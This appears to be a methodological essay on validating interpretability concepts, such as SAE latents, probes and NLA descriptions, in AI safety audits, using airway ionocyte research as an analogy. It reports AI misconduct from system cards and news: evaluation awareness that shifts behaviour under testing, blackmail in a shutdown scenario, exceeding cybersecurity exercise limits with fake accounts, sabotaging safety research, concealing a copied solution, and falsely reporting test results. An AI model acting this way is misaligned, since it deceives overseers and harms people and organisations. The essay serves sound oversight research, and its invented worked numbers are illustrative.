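The probe shows that most of the information for recognising tests was in the model from the start, and that training mainly changed how the model represented it. An auditor who looked only at the latent might instead conclude that the model learned to recognise tests during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. If the probe, like the latent, had started near 0.5 and risen only at the last stage, that stage would be the likely source of the concept.

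If a trait may exist in only one model, its absence from other versions of that model can be evidence for the concept. For example, a candidate concept for promoting a product might be missing from the base model, appear after one stage of fine-tuning, and not appear when the developer repeats that stage without a particular set of documents. This pattern would support the concept even if no unrelated model contains it. The auditor should still train new SAEs on the final version, with different seeds and text, to check that the concept replicates within that model.

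## Change the concept and measure what follows

A latent can reappear with every new seed, in new text and in other models, and still play no part in the behaviour an auditor wants to explain. To test whether it has a role in that behaviour, the auditor has to change the latent and see what happens to the output. Biologists had the same problem with the pulmonary ionocyte, a rare cell in the lining of the airways. They confirmed almost immediately that it exists, but five years later their experiments still gave conflicting results about what it does.

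### A rare cell with half the transcripts

Two groups reported the cell in the same issue of *Nature*. Montoro, Haber and colleagues (2018), in *A revised airway epithelial hierarchy includes CFTR-expressing ionocytes*, sorted 7,193 cells from mouse windpipes into seven clusters. Six matched known cell types, and the seventh resembled ionocytes, cells that move salts through the skin of frogs and fish. Plasschaert, Žilionis and colleagues (2018), in *A single cell atlas of the tracheal epithelium*, found the same cluster in mice and in cultured human airway cells.

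Both groups then looked for the cells with antibodies. Plasschaert and colleagues used one that sticks to FOXI1, a protein that switches on ionocyte genes. The antibody marked 1–2% of the cultured human cells, and those cells lacked the markers of other types. Later studies found ionocytes in healthy and diseased human airways (reviewed in Dudchenko, Ordovas-Montanes and Bingle, 2023, *Respiratory epithelial cell types, states and fates*).

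The discovery attracted attention because of the CFTR gene, which encodes a channel that airway cells use to secrete chloride. Water follows the chloride and keeps mucus thin. Mutations in the gene cause cystic fibrosis, in which thick mucus clogs the lungs. In Montoro and colleagues' data, ionocytes made up 0.42% of the mouse cells but held 54.4% of the CFTR transcripts, so they looked like the main source of chloride secretion.

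Plasschaert and colleagues had some evidence for this. In cultures from seven donors, the chloride current through CFTR rose with the number of ionocytes (correlation 0.83). But seven is a small sample, and donors differ in many ways. The team also used a drug to reduce the number of ionocytes, and the current fell, but the drug also increased the number of ciliated cells.

### Experiments that disagreed

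A more direct test is to disable the FOXI1 gene, so that ionocytes never form. In mouse cultures, Montoro and colleagues found that this removed 87.6% of CFTR expression, yet the CFTR-type current went up. Mice seem to have other cells or channels that make up for the loss. *Mucins and CFTR* (Okuda, Shaffer and Ehre, 2022) describes a human experiment in which disabling FOXI1 caused no loss of chloride secretion. It also reports that secretory cells are far more numerous than ionocytes and are the most common cells with CFTR transcripts in human airways.

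The results were different in ferrets. Yuan, Gasser and colleagues (2023), in *Transgenic ferret models define pulmonary ionocyte diversity and function*, chose ferrets because those with cystic fibrosis develop lung disease much as people do, while mice do not. Ferret cultures without ionocytes had 69% less chloride current and 68% less bicarbonate current. The team also deleted CFTR in the ionocytes of live ferrets but left the cells in place. Mucus then moved out of the windpipe much more slowly, which is good evidence that the channel matters in these cells.

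In *CFTR-rich ionocytes mediate chloride absorption across airway epithelia*, Lei, Traore and colleagues (2023) expected adding ionocytes to human cultures to increase the liquid on the surface. Instead, adding ionocytes reduced the liquid and disabling FOXI1 increased it, so the ionocytes were absorbing liquid. In cells from people with cystic fibrosis, who lack working CFTR, changing the number of ionocytes had almost no effect.

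The measurement method may explain part of the disagreement. Chloride flows through an open channel in whichever direction the voltage and concentrations push it. In a normal airway, sodium absorption creates a voltage that drives chloride inwards through the ionocytes. To measure current, researchers commonly hold the voltage at zero and block sodium absorption with a drug. Lei and colleagues note that ionocytes can secrete chloride under those conditions. The current then shows what ionocytes can do, which may differ from what they do in an airway.

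This does not explain everything. Ferret and human cultures without ionocytes both absorbed liquid more slowly, but the ferret cultures ended up with 40% less liquid than normal, and the human ones with more. The voltage clamp can't explain this difference, because researchers don't use it when they measure liquid. Tümmler (2023), in *Puzzle resolved*, concludes that ionocytes absorb chloride and secretory cells secrete it. That fits the human results well, but the ferret results partly conflict with it, so the title is premature.

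The interventions also had side effects. *In vitro platform to model the function of ionocytes* (2024) reports that human cultures without FOXI1 had no ionocytes but also had fewer ciliated cells. Plasschaert and colleagues added extra FOXI1 and got more ionocytes, but also an unfamiliar kind of cell. According to Tümmler, Lei and colleagues raised ionocytes from at most 0.5% of cells to about 4%, well above the normal range for these cultures.

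Lei and colleagues have better evidence than the overexpression experiment alone, because they reached the same conclusion using another method. They disabled barttin, a protein required by chloride channels on the inner side of the ionocyte. Absorption fell, although the number of ionocytes stayed the same. Adding barttin and its channel to other airway cells increased absorption.

Even so, the absorption may have little to do with cystic fibrosis, the illness that made researchers interested in the cell, because people born with faulty barttin do not develop the lung disease. Similarly, a latent can affect a model's output without causing the behaviour that prompted the audit.

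### Removing a latent

The simplest test on a model is ablation. If latent $i$ has strength $z_i$ and decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$, the auditor subtracts its contribution from the activations:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Everything else in $\mathbf{x}$ stays the same, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. This matters because an auditor who ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction instead would also change the output through the reconstruction error. If the latent is active at nearly every token, a strength of zero is itself abnormal, and it is better to set the latent to its average strength, $\bar{z}_i$:

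$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - (z_i - \bar{z}_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Let $B(\mathbf{x})$ be the behaviour of interest when the model continues from $\mathbf{x}$, such as its probability of refusing a request. The effect of the ablation is the average change over the test prompts:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left[B(\mathbf{x}) - B(\mathbf{x}')\right]$$

If $\Delta$ is clearly above zero, the latent is necessary for some of the behaviour on those prompts.

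A $\Delta$ of zero is harder to interpret, because other parts of the model may compensate, just as mice seem to compensate for missing ionocytes. A sibling latent can also sustain the behaviour, so an auditor who removes two siblings one at a time may wrongly dismiss both.

The siblings and children from the earlier check for fragments are therefore good candidates to remove as a group. The auditor can also look for latents in later layers that become more active after the ablation, then repeat the ablation while holding those latents at their original strengths to measure how much they had compensated for the missing one.

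### Adding a latent

Steering works in the opposite direction. The auditor adds the decoder vector at a chosen strength, $\alpha$:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

If adding the latent makes the behaviour appear, the latent is sufficient for it in that context and at that strength. In Heidari and colleagues' experiment of this kind, adding their direction made models show more signs of evaluation awareness.

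Steering is most likely to mislead when $\alpha$ is too large. Many language models rescale the activations to a standard length before each layer uses them. Suppose $\mathbf{x}$ has a length of 100 and the auditor adds a perpendicular vector of the same length. The sum has a length of 141, so rescaling shrinks $\mathbf{x}$'s contribution to 71% of its former size. Adding a vector of length 300 shrinks it to 32%. This happens whatever the added vector represents, and a model whose information about a request has shrunk by two-thirds may refuse simply because it can't make sense of the request.

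To avoid this, the auditor should first measure how strong the latent is on ordinary texts that activate it. If the decoder vector has a length of 1, $\alpha$ is in the same units as $z_i$, so the two can be compared directly. Suppose the latent's typical strength on tests is 6 and only 1% of its activations exceed 9. An effect at $\alpha = 6$ is then evidence about what can happen in normal use. An effect that appears only at $\alpha = 30$ was produced under artificial conditions and may not occur in normal use.

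### Swapping values between paired prompts

Activation swapping uses strengths that the model produced itself. The auditor writes pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as the same dangerous request framed as a benchmark item ($T$) and as a message from a real user ($R$). Both should have the same number of tokens, so that positions correspond. The auditor then runs the model on $R$ but gives the latent the strength it had on $T$:

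$$\mathbf{x}'_R = \mathbf{x}_R + (z_T - z_R)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The result is a measure of mediation, the share of the difference between the prompts that passes through the latent:

$$M = \frac{B(\mathbf{x}'_R) - B(\mathbf{x}_R)}{B(\mathbf{x}_T) - B(\mathbf{x}_R)}$$

If the model refuses 60% of the real-user versions and 90% of the test versions, and the swap raises the 60% to 70%, then $M$ is one-third.

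Swapping in both directions is useful because the two results can differ. If either of two latents is enough for a refusal, adding one to the real-user prompt produces the whole effect, but removing one from the test prompt does nothing. If the refusal requires both, adding one does nothing, but removing one eliminates the whole effect.

Swapping has a less obvious flaw: a direction can change the output even though the model doesn't normally use it. Take two perpendicular directions of length 1. The activations have a value of 2 along $\mathbf{u}$ on test prompts and 0 on real-user prompts, but no later layer responds to $\mathbf{u}$. Later layers would respond to $\mathbf{v}$ with a refusal, but its value is 0 on both kinds of prompt. The model's real refusals come from information at another token. Now consider the direction halfway between them:

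$$\mathbf{d} = \frac{\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This direction separates the prompts perfectly, since test activations lie $\sqrt{2}$ along it and real-user activations lie at 0. Swapping the test value into a real-user prompt adds $\sqrt{2}\,\mathbf{d}$, which equals $\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{v}$. That sets the value along $\mathbf{v}$ to 1, which neither prompt produces, and the model refuses. The direction has therefore passed tests of both detection and mediation, even though the model did not use it for anything.

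Ablation would not reliably expose the problem, because subtracting $\mathbf{d}$ from a test prompt sets the value along $\mathbf{v}$ to −1, which is just as unnatural. A better check is to swap the entire activation vector at the same token and layer. In this example, the full swap changes only the value along $\mathbf{u}$ and has no effect. When swapping one direction has a larger effect than swapping the whole vector, it has probably activated a pathway that the model wasn't using.

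### Controls for size and specificity

All three tests need a comparison with random directions of the same size, applied at the same tokens. If $r$ of $N$ random directions have at least as large an effect as the latent, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + r}{1 + N}$$

With 19 random directions, the lowest possible p-value is 0.05, and with 99 it is 0.01. Random directions are a fairly weak control, because many of them point where the activations hardly vary and later layers may not respond to changes there. Decoder vectors from unrelated latents are a stricter control. For ablation, the control latents should also be about as active as the candidate, since removing a latent that is never active has no effect.

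The auditor should also change the latent for the closest alternative concept, such as school exams. If that has the same effect on refusals, the effect isn't specific to recognising tests.

The auditor should test the model on unrelated tasks, such as arithmetic or translation, to check whether the intervention is just damaging it. These tests should be run at every intervention strength, including half, one, two and four times the latent's typical strength. An effect that grows steadily through the natural range while arithmetic accuracy holds is much more convincing than one that appears suddenly at the highest strengths.

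An auditor who intervenes on many latents also has to control the false discovery rate. A successful edit does not prove that the latent is one of the model's own units, because Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs with near-random directions did about as well on causal editing as fully trained ones.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor suspects that a model refuses dangerous requests partly because it takes them for tests. The auditor writes 200 requests, each in a test version and a real-user version, and adds arithmetic problems as the unrelated task. The candidate latent has two siblings, and its strength is typically 6 on the test versions and close to 0 on the real-user versions. The numbers in the table are invented.

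| Intervention | Refusals, test version | Refusals, real-user version | Arithmetic correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 95% |
| Remove the test latent | 84% | 60% | 95% |
| Remove the test latent and its siblings | 69% | 59% | 94% |
| Remove three equally active control latents | 89% | 60% | 95% |
| Remove the school-exam latent | 88% | 60% | 95% |
| Add the test latent at 6 | 91% | 71% | 95% |
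| Add the school-exam latent at 6 | 90% | 63% | 95% |
| Add a random direction at 6 | 90% | 61% | 95% |
| Add the test latent at 30 | 97% | 96% | 58% |
| Add a random direction at 30 | 95% | 93% | 55% |
| Swap the test latent and its siblings | 70% | 79% | – |
| Swap all activations at that layer | 62% | 88% | – |

At a natural strength, steering with the test latent raises refusals of real-user requests by 11 points, compared with 3 for the school-exam latent and 1 for a random direction. Steering at a strength of 30 makes the model refuse nearly everything, but this is the least useful result because a random direction does the same and the model's arithmetic collapses.

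Removing only the test latent lowers refusals of the test versions by 6 percentage points, or 12 requests. The auditor can check whether that is luck by counting how many requests changed in each direction. If 14 went from refusal to compliance and two went the other way, chance would produce a split at least that uneven, in that direction, about 0.2% of the time.

The group matters much more than the single latent. The test framing adds 30 points to the refusal rate, and removing all three latents takes away 21 of them. Swapping the group's values moves refusals by 20 points in one direction and 19 in the other, so the group mediates about two-thirds of the framing's effect. Swapping all the activations moves refusals more, by 28 points each way, so there is no sign that the group works through an artificial route.

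The auditor could fairly write that these three latents account for about two-thirds of the extra refusals on tests, but not that the model refuses because it recognises tests. It refuses 60% of the requests even when they seem to come from real users, and removing the latents barely changes that rate.

### Predicting which latents will steer

An auditor with hundreds of candidates can't rely much on good labels to choose which ones to test. Jedryszek and Crook picked 300 latents at random from an ordinary SAE for Pythia 70M and added each one at a strength of 5 while the model continued three prompts. GPT-5.1 then scored whether the steered text was more closely related to the latent's label than the unsteered text was. Steering succeeded in only 57 of 900 trials (6.3%).

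The accuracy of a latent's label hardly predicted its success, with a correlation of 0.06. In the SAE with the penalty, the correlation was 0.14 and the success rate was 13.0%, twice the rate without the penalty. But that rate leaves out 115 of the 300 latents, which had no valid label to test against. Counting them as failures would lower it to 8.0%, so much of the improvement may come from excluding the latents that were hardest to interpret. The researchers also used one strength for all latents, which may have been too weak for some and too strong for others, so a low success rate doesn't show that the latents that failed have no function.

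Labels predict so little partly because they describe when a latent is active, while its effect depends on what later layers do with it. In May 2026, Anthropic researchers reported asking a model for the colour of grass and finding two latents active at the same token. Both had top passages about green and appeared to promote the word "green". Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other had no effect.

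The latents came from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents can write to several later layers. To see which later latents each one feeds into, the researchers ranked its connections by TWERA, a measure that combines the weights linking two latents with how they tend to be active together. The latent that changed the answer fed into latents for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other fed into latents for hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use for colours. The researchers therefore asked for the hex value of green, and inhibiting the second latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The first prompt could not reveal this function, so a failed ablation on one task is weak evidence that a latent does nothing.

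They then tested the idea on ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents, in each of which only one affected the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The score is

$$\frac{\text{rank of the correct latent} - 1}{\text{number of candidates} - 1}$$

so 0 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5.

| What the ranking model saw | Average score |
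|---|---|
| Top passages | 0.457 |
| Top passages and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Top passages and later latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, a score of 0.457 means the correct latent ranked about 2.4 on average, and 0.355 means it ranked about 2.1, compared with 2.5 for guessing. The information that usually goes into a label was almost useless for this task, and the connections helped a little. With only ten groups, a random ranking would do at least as well as the best score about one time in ten. For now, connections are a reasonable way to decide which latents to test first, but they can't replace the test.

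Anthropic also tried the method on a safety problem. In a standard scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Of several latents that seemed to represent desperation, only one fed into latents that suggested acting on it, while the others fed into latents for discussing it. When the researchers added each of these desperation latents to the model's activations, only the one linked to acting made the model resort to blackmail.

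This shows that the latent can be sufficient for blackmail, and that its connections distinguished it from the other candidates. It does not show that desperation drives blackmail when nobody is steering the model. To test that, an auditor would need to remove the latent in cases where the model blackmails unprompted. The model normally refuses after recognising the test, so adding the latent might cause blackmail by weakening that recognition rather than by making the model act on desperation. To check this, an auditor could ask the steered model whether the scenario is a test, and measure whether the latents for recognising tests are as active as before.

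## Decide what the concept may support in an audit

Few auditors could run all of these tests on every concept they find, and they don't need to. If an auditor uses a concept only to choose which transcripts to read, it can be wrong half the time and still save work. It needs much better evidence if a developer cites it as a reason to release a model. Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, contain examples of both uses.

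### Findings in Anthropic's 2026 system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are one model with different safeguards, gives three measurements of how often the model recognised its tests. Researchers sampled 300 tokens from the model's side of each transcript and scored them with probes for three related directions. They ran the same tokens through a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a model that turns activations into short descriptions, and counted the descriptions that mentioned a test. They also asked the model afterwards how likely the transcript was to be artificial.

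All three methods separated tests from real coding sessions inside Anthropic, and all three gave higher scores to more suspicious scenarios. But their scores were weakly correlated. The methods differed most on tests adapted from real sessions, which had probe scores similar to those of real use but much higher NLA scores. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness may have several parts, or that some of the measurements are noisy or flawed.

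The researchers then suppressed each of the three directions in 200 audit scenarios. As controls, they suppressed five directions from irrelevant contrasts, such as a train arriving and a train leaving. Suppressing the direction for behaving differently when observed had the clearest effect. The model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, but some controls changed misbehaviour by a comparable amount. Suppressing the direction that most directly contrasted a test with a conversation had no more effect than the controls, and other researchers had found that this direction may also affect how friendly the model is. These results are some evidence that representations of being observed improve the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that recognising a test does.

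Anthropic also studied grader awareness, meaning signs that the model represents how someone will grade its work. NLA descriptions mentioned graders mostly in coding tasks where the model could win reward by exploiting another model's grading, and probes showed the same pattern. Real coding sessions showed little grader awareness. When researchers suppressed the directions for it, the model less often advertised its own good conduct or announced that it had followed instructions. But when they made training prompts look more like real use, these habits declined while grader awareness fell only modestly, so grader awareness can't be the whole cause of the habits.

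The evidence is much thinner in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The model counted one receipt twice while checking expenses, and the NLA's descriptions at that point included "maybe the grader is lenient", although the prompt didn't mention grading. Similarly, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a long emotional-support conversation in which an NLA description read "a reward-model scoring example". That conversation was artificial, so a language model that read only the text might have written the same thing. Neither analysis reports a comparison with such a model.

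| Finding | Second method | Intervention with controls | Error rates | Version studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test awareness, Mythos 5 | Yes, with weak agreement | Yes | Only for telling tests from real use | Final |
| Grader awareness, Mythos 5 | Yes, probes agreed | Yes | None reported | A different version |
| Hidden graders, Opus 5 | None reported | None reported | None reported | Early |
| Hidden graders, Fable 5.1 | None reported | None reported | None reported | Early |

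None of the four analyses reports whether a second NLA, trained with a new seed, gives the same descriptions. The test-awareness study also lacks real conversations with stakes as high as those in the tests, an important kind of near-miss, because Anthropic had no reliable source of them.

Anthropic warns that NLAs can hallucinate, and that a description shows only that the model associates its situation with a concept. In one Mythos 5 transcript, the model refused to continue a harmful document while NLA descriptions mentioned a test. Anthropic wrote that it could not determine whether suspicion of a test contributed to the refusal.

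According to the blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that 43% of audit transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10 for evaluation awareness, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. A score of 6 means that the readouts connect the awareness to a specific choice the model made. That is a causal claim, but it is based on another model's reading of the readouts. cheema objects that the card gives little or no information about how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

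### A dispute about the cause of good behaviour

A good test result can mean different things depending on its cause. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos 5 had exceeded the limits of a cybersecurity exercise in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how its actions affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was due to better training or awareness of the test. If the models behaved better because they recognised the test, the improvement might disappear in real use.

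AISI gave a similar warning about its own results in the Opus 5 card. Opus 5 continued to compromise safety research in 2 of 1,482 samples (0.1%), compared with 13.6% for Mythos 5. All the models could tell these tests from real use when asked, so AISI could not be confident that the result represents real behaviour. An intervention that suppresses test recognition could help resolve this doubt if it passes the controls for size and specificity, but a latent's label or an NLA description cannot resolve it.

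### Match the evidence to the use

| Use | Evidence needed | Suitable wording |
|---|---|---|
| A lead | A few convincing examples | "led us to review these transcripts" |
| A description of what the model represents | Fresh texts, near-misses, baselines and repeated extraction | "is consistent with" |
| A stated cause | An intervention on the behaviour in question, with controls | "accounts for part of" |
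| A monitor | Error rates on the kind of text it will monitor | "catches 90% of cases and flags 1% of others" |
| A claim of absence | Proof that the method detects known cases | "not found by a method that detects 90% of known cases" |

A concept can point reviewers to a transcript worth reading even when its label is wrong. During Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5, a probe for boredom flagged a transcript in which the model had found the finished solution in a project's history and used it without telling the user. A reviewer could confirm this by reading the transcript, without knowing what the probe was tracking.

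The auditor should separate what the transcript proves from what the concept adds. In one case in the Fable 5.1 card, an early version of the model wrote that a new game strategy "wins decisively" in its test runs. It had no tools for running code, so the transcript is enough to show that the statement was false. The auditor needs the NLA's descriptions of the results as invented only to support the further claim that the model knew it was making them up.

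### Why most alarms about a rare concept are false

A monitor has to work on ordinary traffic, where the cases it looks for may be very rare. Suppose a latent is active on 90% of true cases and 1% of others, and one conversation in 1,000 is a true case. Of 100,000 conversations, 100 are true cases and the latent catches 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the other 99,900. Only 90 of its 1,089 alarms are correct, or about 8%. In general,

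$$\text{share of alarms that are correct} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

where $s$ is the share of true cases that the latent catches, $f$ is the share of other cases that it flags, and $p$ is the share of all cases that are true.

The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common the true cases are. If the latent's strengths follow two normal distributions with the same spread, these error rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.995, so an auditor who reported only the AUROC would make the monitor seem almost perfect.

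Biologists who sort rare cells have the same difficulty. Ionocytes made up 0.42% of the mouse cells in Montoro and colleagues' study. If an antibody marked 90% of ionocytes and 1% of other cells, nearly three-quarters of the marked cells would not be ionocytes.

For half the latent's alarms to be correct, it could flag at most about 0.09% of ordinary conversations. Confirming a rate that low would take about 3,300 ordinary conversations with no false alarms. Reading them at two minutes each would take 110 hours.

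Running a second check on the flagged conversations often takes less work. If it has the same error rates as the first check and its errors are independent of the first check's, it keeps 81 of the 90 true cases and only about 10 of the 999 false ones, so 89% of the remaining alarms are correct. But if half the false alarms also trigger the second check, only 14% are correct. A probe that tracks the same formal wording as the latent would therefore be a poor second check, and a person who reads the conversation would be a better one.

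### When silence is evidence

An auditor may also want to cite the inactivity of a relevant latent as evidence that a model didn't recognise its safety tests. This is weak evidence unless the latent would have been active if the model had recognised them.

In Anthropic's study of grader awareness, NLAs and probes both found signs of the concept, but the researchers couldn't measure it with SAEs. An auditor with only the SAEs might have missed this evidence and reported that the model had no grader awareness. Anthropic suggests that its SAEs lacked the right latents or that its method of interpreting them was inadequate.

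How much silence proves depends mainly on $s$. Suppose the auditor starts out 50% confident that the model recognised a test, and the latent is inactive. The remaining probability is

$$\frac{1-s}{(1-s)+(1-f)}$$

With $f$ at 1%, this is 9% if the latent catches 90% of known cases, but 41% if it catches only 30%. If nobody has measured $s$, the auditor can't say how far the probability should fall. To show with 95% confidence that $s$ is above 90%, the auditor needs to test the latent on at least 29 known cases and find no misses.

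One way to get known cases is to train a hidden trait into a model and check whether the method finds it. Wu and Che did this with six models, and their top-ranked latent matched the planted trait in every one. This is encouraging, but the true success rate could be as low as 61% even if the six runs were independent, and they probably were not, because they used only three traits and two original models.

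A stricter experiment would hide from the auditors which models have the trait, and would include models without it, since otherwise auditors could get a perfect score by flagging every model. Suppose a developer prepares 30 models with a planted trait and 30 without, and the auditors flag 27 of those with the trait and 3 of those without. Their method then has an estimated $s$ of 90% and an estimated $f$ of 10%.

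A good result on a planted trait may not carry over to a real one, which may appear much less often. If the real trait appears in one conversation in 1,000 and the latent catches 90% of cases, an auditor who checks 1,000 conversations has a 41% chance of catching none. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,300 conversations. With a false-positive rate $f$ of 1%, the auditor would also have to read and rule out about 33 false alarms.

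### One concept from start to finish

Suppose an auditor finds latent 31,207 in an SAE with 65,536 latents, and the passages that activate it most are benchmark questions. The auditor hopes to use the latent to explain why the model refuses dangerous requests, to flag real conversations that the model mistakes for tests, and to show that the model didn't recognise some of its safety tests. All the numbers are invented, and the intervention results come from the earlier refusal experiment.

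1. The auditor writes the label "tests of the model, but not exams meant for people". The latent must reach an AUROC of 0.85 against ordinary chats, and 0.70 both against near-misses and for each version of each factor in the crossed design.
2. On fresh texts, the latent scores 0.95 against ordinary chats and 0.81 against school exams and job interviews, so it passes.
3. Two siblings respond to coding tests and role-play tests. Adding them to a probe raises its F1 score from 0.70 to 0.79, so the auditor treats the three latents as a group and adds up their strengths.
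4. In the crossed design, the group scores at least 0.74 for every version of every factor except one. In Turkish it scores 0.53, and it fails.
5. The auditor asks the model directly whether the Turkish texts are tests, and it is right 88% of the time. The model can therefore recognise Turkish tests, at least when asked, but the group doesn't track this. The auditor narrows the label to "tests of the model written in English".
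6. The old texts led to the new label, so they can't test it. On 400 new English texts, the group scores 0.91, compared with 0.74 for the best random direction, 0.79 for a partly frozen SAE and 0.83 for an untrained model.
7. The main latent reappears in all 14 SAEs with new seeds. One sibling reappears in only five, but a small group of nearby latents does about as well in every run. The auditor makes the claim about the group.
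8. The main latent also reappears in 12 of 14 SAEs trained on other text. A separately trained probe and the group each classify 83% of texts correctly and agree on 80%. They would agree on 72% if their mistakes were independent, so they share some mistakes.
9. The test framing adds 30 points to the refusal rate, and swapping the group's strengths between paired prompts moves refusals by about 20 points. The control interventions have much smaller effects.
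10. To measure error rates, the auditor needs real conversations that the model took for tests, and finds candidates by asking the model afterwards. This may include too many, because Anthropic warns that a model can reach that conclusion only after someone asks. When the auditor sets the threshold to flag 1% of other conversations, the group catches 33% of these cases.

The ninth step supports the explanation of refusals, but only for English requests like the ones in the experiment. The tenth step rules out the monitor, which would miss two-thirds of true cases. If one conversation in 1,000 is a true case, only about 3% of the monitor's alarms would be correct.

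The auditor can lower the threshold for the claim of absence, because a missed case is worse than a false alarm for that claim. At a threshold that flags 20% of other conversations, the group catches 85% of true cases. If the group then stays inactive on a safety test, the probability that the model recognised the test falls from 50% to about 16%. At the monitor's threshold, it would fall only to 40%. Even 16% is too high to report that the model didn't recognise the test, so the auditor drops the claim.

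### The validation record

A one-page record lets a reader see what the auditor tested and what failed. For this case, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and tool | Release candidate 3, layer 20, SAE with 65,536 latents |
| Candidate | Latent 31,207 and two siblings, with their strengths added |
| Search | All 65,536 latents, using separate labelling texts |
| Original label | Tests of the model, but not exams meant for people |
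| Current label | Tests of the model written in English |
| Failed test | AUROC of 0.53 in Turkish, against a limit of 0.70 |
| Result on new texts | AUROC of 0.91; strongest baseline 0.83 |
| New seeds | Main latent in 14 of 14 runs, weakest sibling in 5 of 14 |
| Other text and methods | Main latent in 12 of 14 runs; shares some mistakes with a probe |
| Intervention | Moves refusals by about 20 of the 30 points that the test framing adds |
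| Error rates | Catches 33% at 1% false alarms, or 85% at 20% |
| Not tested | Other languages, long conversations, other models |
| Permitted claim | "On these English requests, the group accounts for about two-thirds of the extra refusals on tests" |
| Uses ruled out | Monitoring; claims that the model did not recognise a test |
| Valid for | Release candidate 3 only |

The failed test belongs in the record because it explains why the label mentions English. Without it, a later auditor might think the restriction was accidental and drop it. The list of untested conditions keeps readers from assuming that the group works on long conversations just because the record reports no problems with them.

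Outside reviewers would also benefit. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Centre for AI Security and Safety, assessed the card's transparency and verifiability rather than the model itself. Reviewers who see only a system card can't rerun an intervention, but they could check whether the developer's claims match its records.

### When to validate again

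A record covers one version of a model. Further training can change what a latent responds to and what the model does with the same information. Anthropic found that grader awareness rose during training in the coding tasks where it was most common, so a measurement from an early version may not describe the released model. The NLA findings for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 have this limitation.

The effect of recognising a test can change quickly between releases. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave two models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying it was part of a benchmark. The line reduced cheating from 57% to 53% in Fable 5.1, but from 34% to 7% in Fable 5.2, released about ten weeks later. peralice calls the work tentative, and it tested only one sentence in one task. Still, an auditor who found that test recognition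 hardly affected cheating in Fable 5.1 would have been wrong to assume the same of Fable 5.2.

After the model has had ordinary further training, the auditor can start by rerunning the labelled texts through it and training a new probe. If the latent's AUROC has fallen and the probe's has not, the auditor needs a new candidate latent. If both are unchanged, the label probably still holds. Either way, the auditor needs to run a new intervention to support any claim about cause.

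If a developer trains the model against the concept, the auditor needs to fully revalidate it. When training penalises the model for activating a latent, the model may stop recognising tests, or it may represent them in a way that the latent doesn't capture. Either way, the latent stops activating. To tell the two apart, the auditor needs methods that weren't used in the training and new cases with known answers.

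Developers can have a similar effect without using the latent in training. Suppose every version of a model recognises tests, and a check misses this in 10% of versions. A developer who keeps retraining until a version passes has a 65% chance of getting one within ten attempts ($1 - 0.9^{10}$), even though that version still recognises tests. Anthropic says it never used probe scores as a direct training signal for Mythos 5, but sometimes fixed training problems that the probes had revealed. Fixing such problems is sensible, but the developer should then use a different check to show that the fix worked.

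### Validation on a release schedule

Developers could object that this validation is too slow. Anthropic published system cards for three new models in the twelve weeks from 9 June to 1 September 2026. By the time an auditor had trained 14 SAEs, written crossed texts and read thousands of conversations, the developer might have replaced the model being audited. If validation is too expensive, developers may also stop reporting internal evidence, and auditors would lose useful leads.

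Auditors can do some of this work early. They can reuse texts, near-misses, limits and analysis code from one model to the next, and train SAEs with different seeds in parallel. They then need to run only the tests that depend on the model's final version, such as the interventions.

The standard of evidence can also depend on the stakes. An afternoon of reading is enough for a lead, because a wrong one wastes only the reader's time. A claim that helps to justify a release needs the full set of tests for its use, because a mistake could expose the public to a dangerous model. When there isn't time for those tests, the auditor should make a weaker claim rather than lower the standard. For example, the auditor can report without further tests that the NLA's descriptions mentioned a grader, but not yet that the model was trying to please one.

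This arrangement is weakest just before a release, when the most important claims tend to come up and the developer has the least time and the strongest reason to call a claim minor. So the developer and the auditor should agree in advance which claims would affect the release decision and what evidence each one needs. If a claim of absence is on that list and nobody has measured the method's sensitivity by the deadline, the developer has to make the case for release without that claim.
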